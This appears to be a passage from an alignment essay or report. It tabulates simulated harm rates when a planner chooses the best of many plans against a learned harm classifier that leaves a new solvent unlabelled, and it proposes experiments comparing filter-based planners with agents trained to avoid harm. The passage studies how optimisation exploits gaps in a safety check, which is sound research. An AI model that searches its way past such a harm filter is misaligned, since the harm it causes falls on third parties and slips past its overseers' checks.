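| Effect of the new solvent | Chance of harm, 1 plan | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Average excess in harmful plans, best of 100 |
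|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans well | 5% | 39% | 98% | 0.59 units |
| Does nothing | 5% | 38% | 90% | 0.46 units |
| Spoils the cleaning | 5% | 26% | 33% | 0.14 units |

The chance of harm rises in all three cases, even when the planner has a reason to avoid the new solvent. The search pushes the old solvent towards ten units, so a small amount of the new one is enough to break the limit. A rising rate would therefore not prove that the search was favouring the unlabelled cause of harm. To show that, researchers would also have to compare the objectives and measure the size of each violation. If the labels covered the new solvent and the learner found the true rule, the rate would be zero in every cell.

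The same set-up could test replies to the argument. To test the case for better learning, researchers could give the labels to a small classifier and to a large language model, once with the variables named as solvents and once with meaningless names. If background knowledge supplies what the labels leave out, the language model's harm rate should stay low only when the variables have their real names, and it should stay low at 10,000 plans as well as at ten.

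One test of Turner's view would compare a planner that uses the harm concept only as a filter with an agent trained to avoid harm for its own sake. Both would need the same labels and the same chance to ask a chemist before using something new. If Turner is right, the second agent would ask more often when the new solvent offers a large gain. If it used the solvent as readily as the first, its concern for the river would not have protected against the gap in its knowledge.
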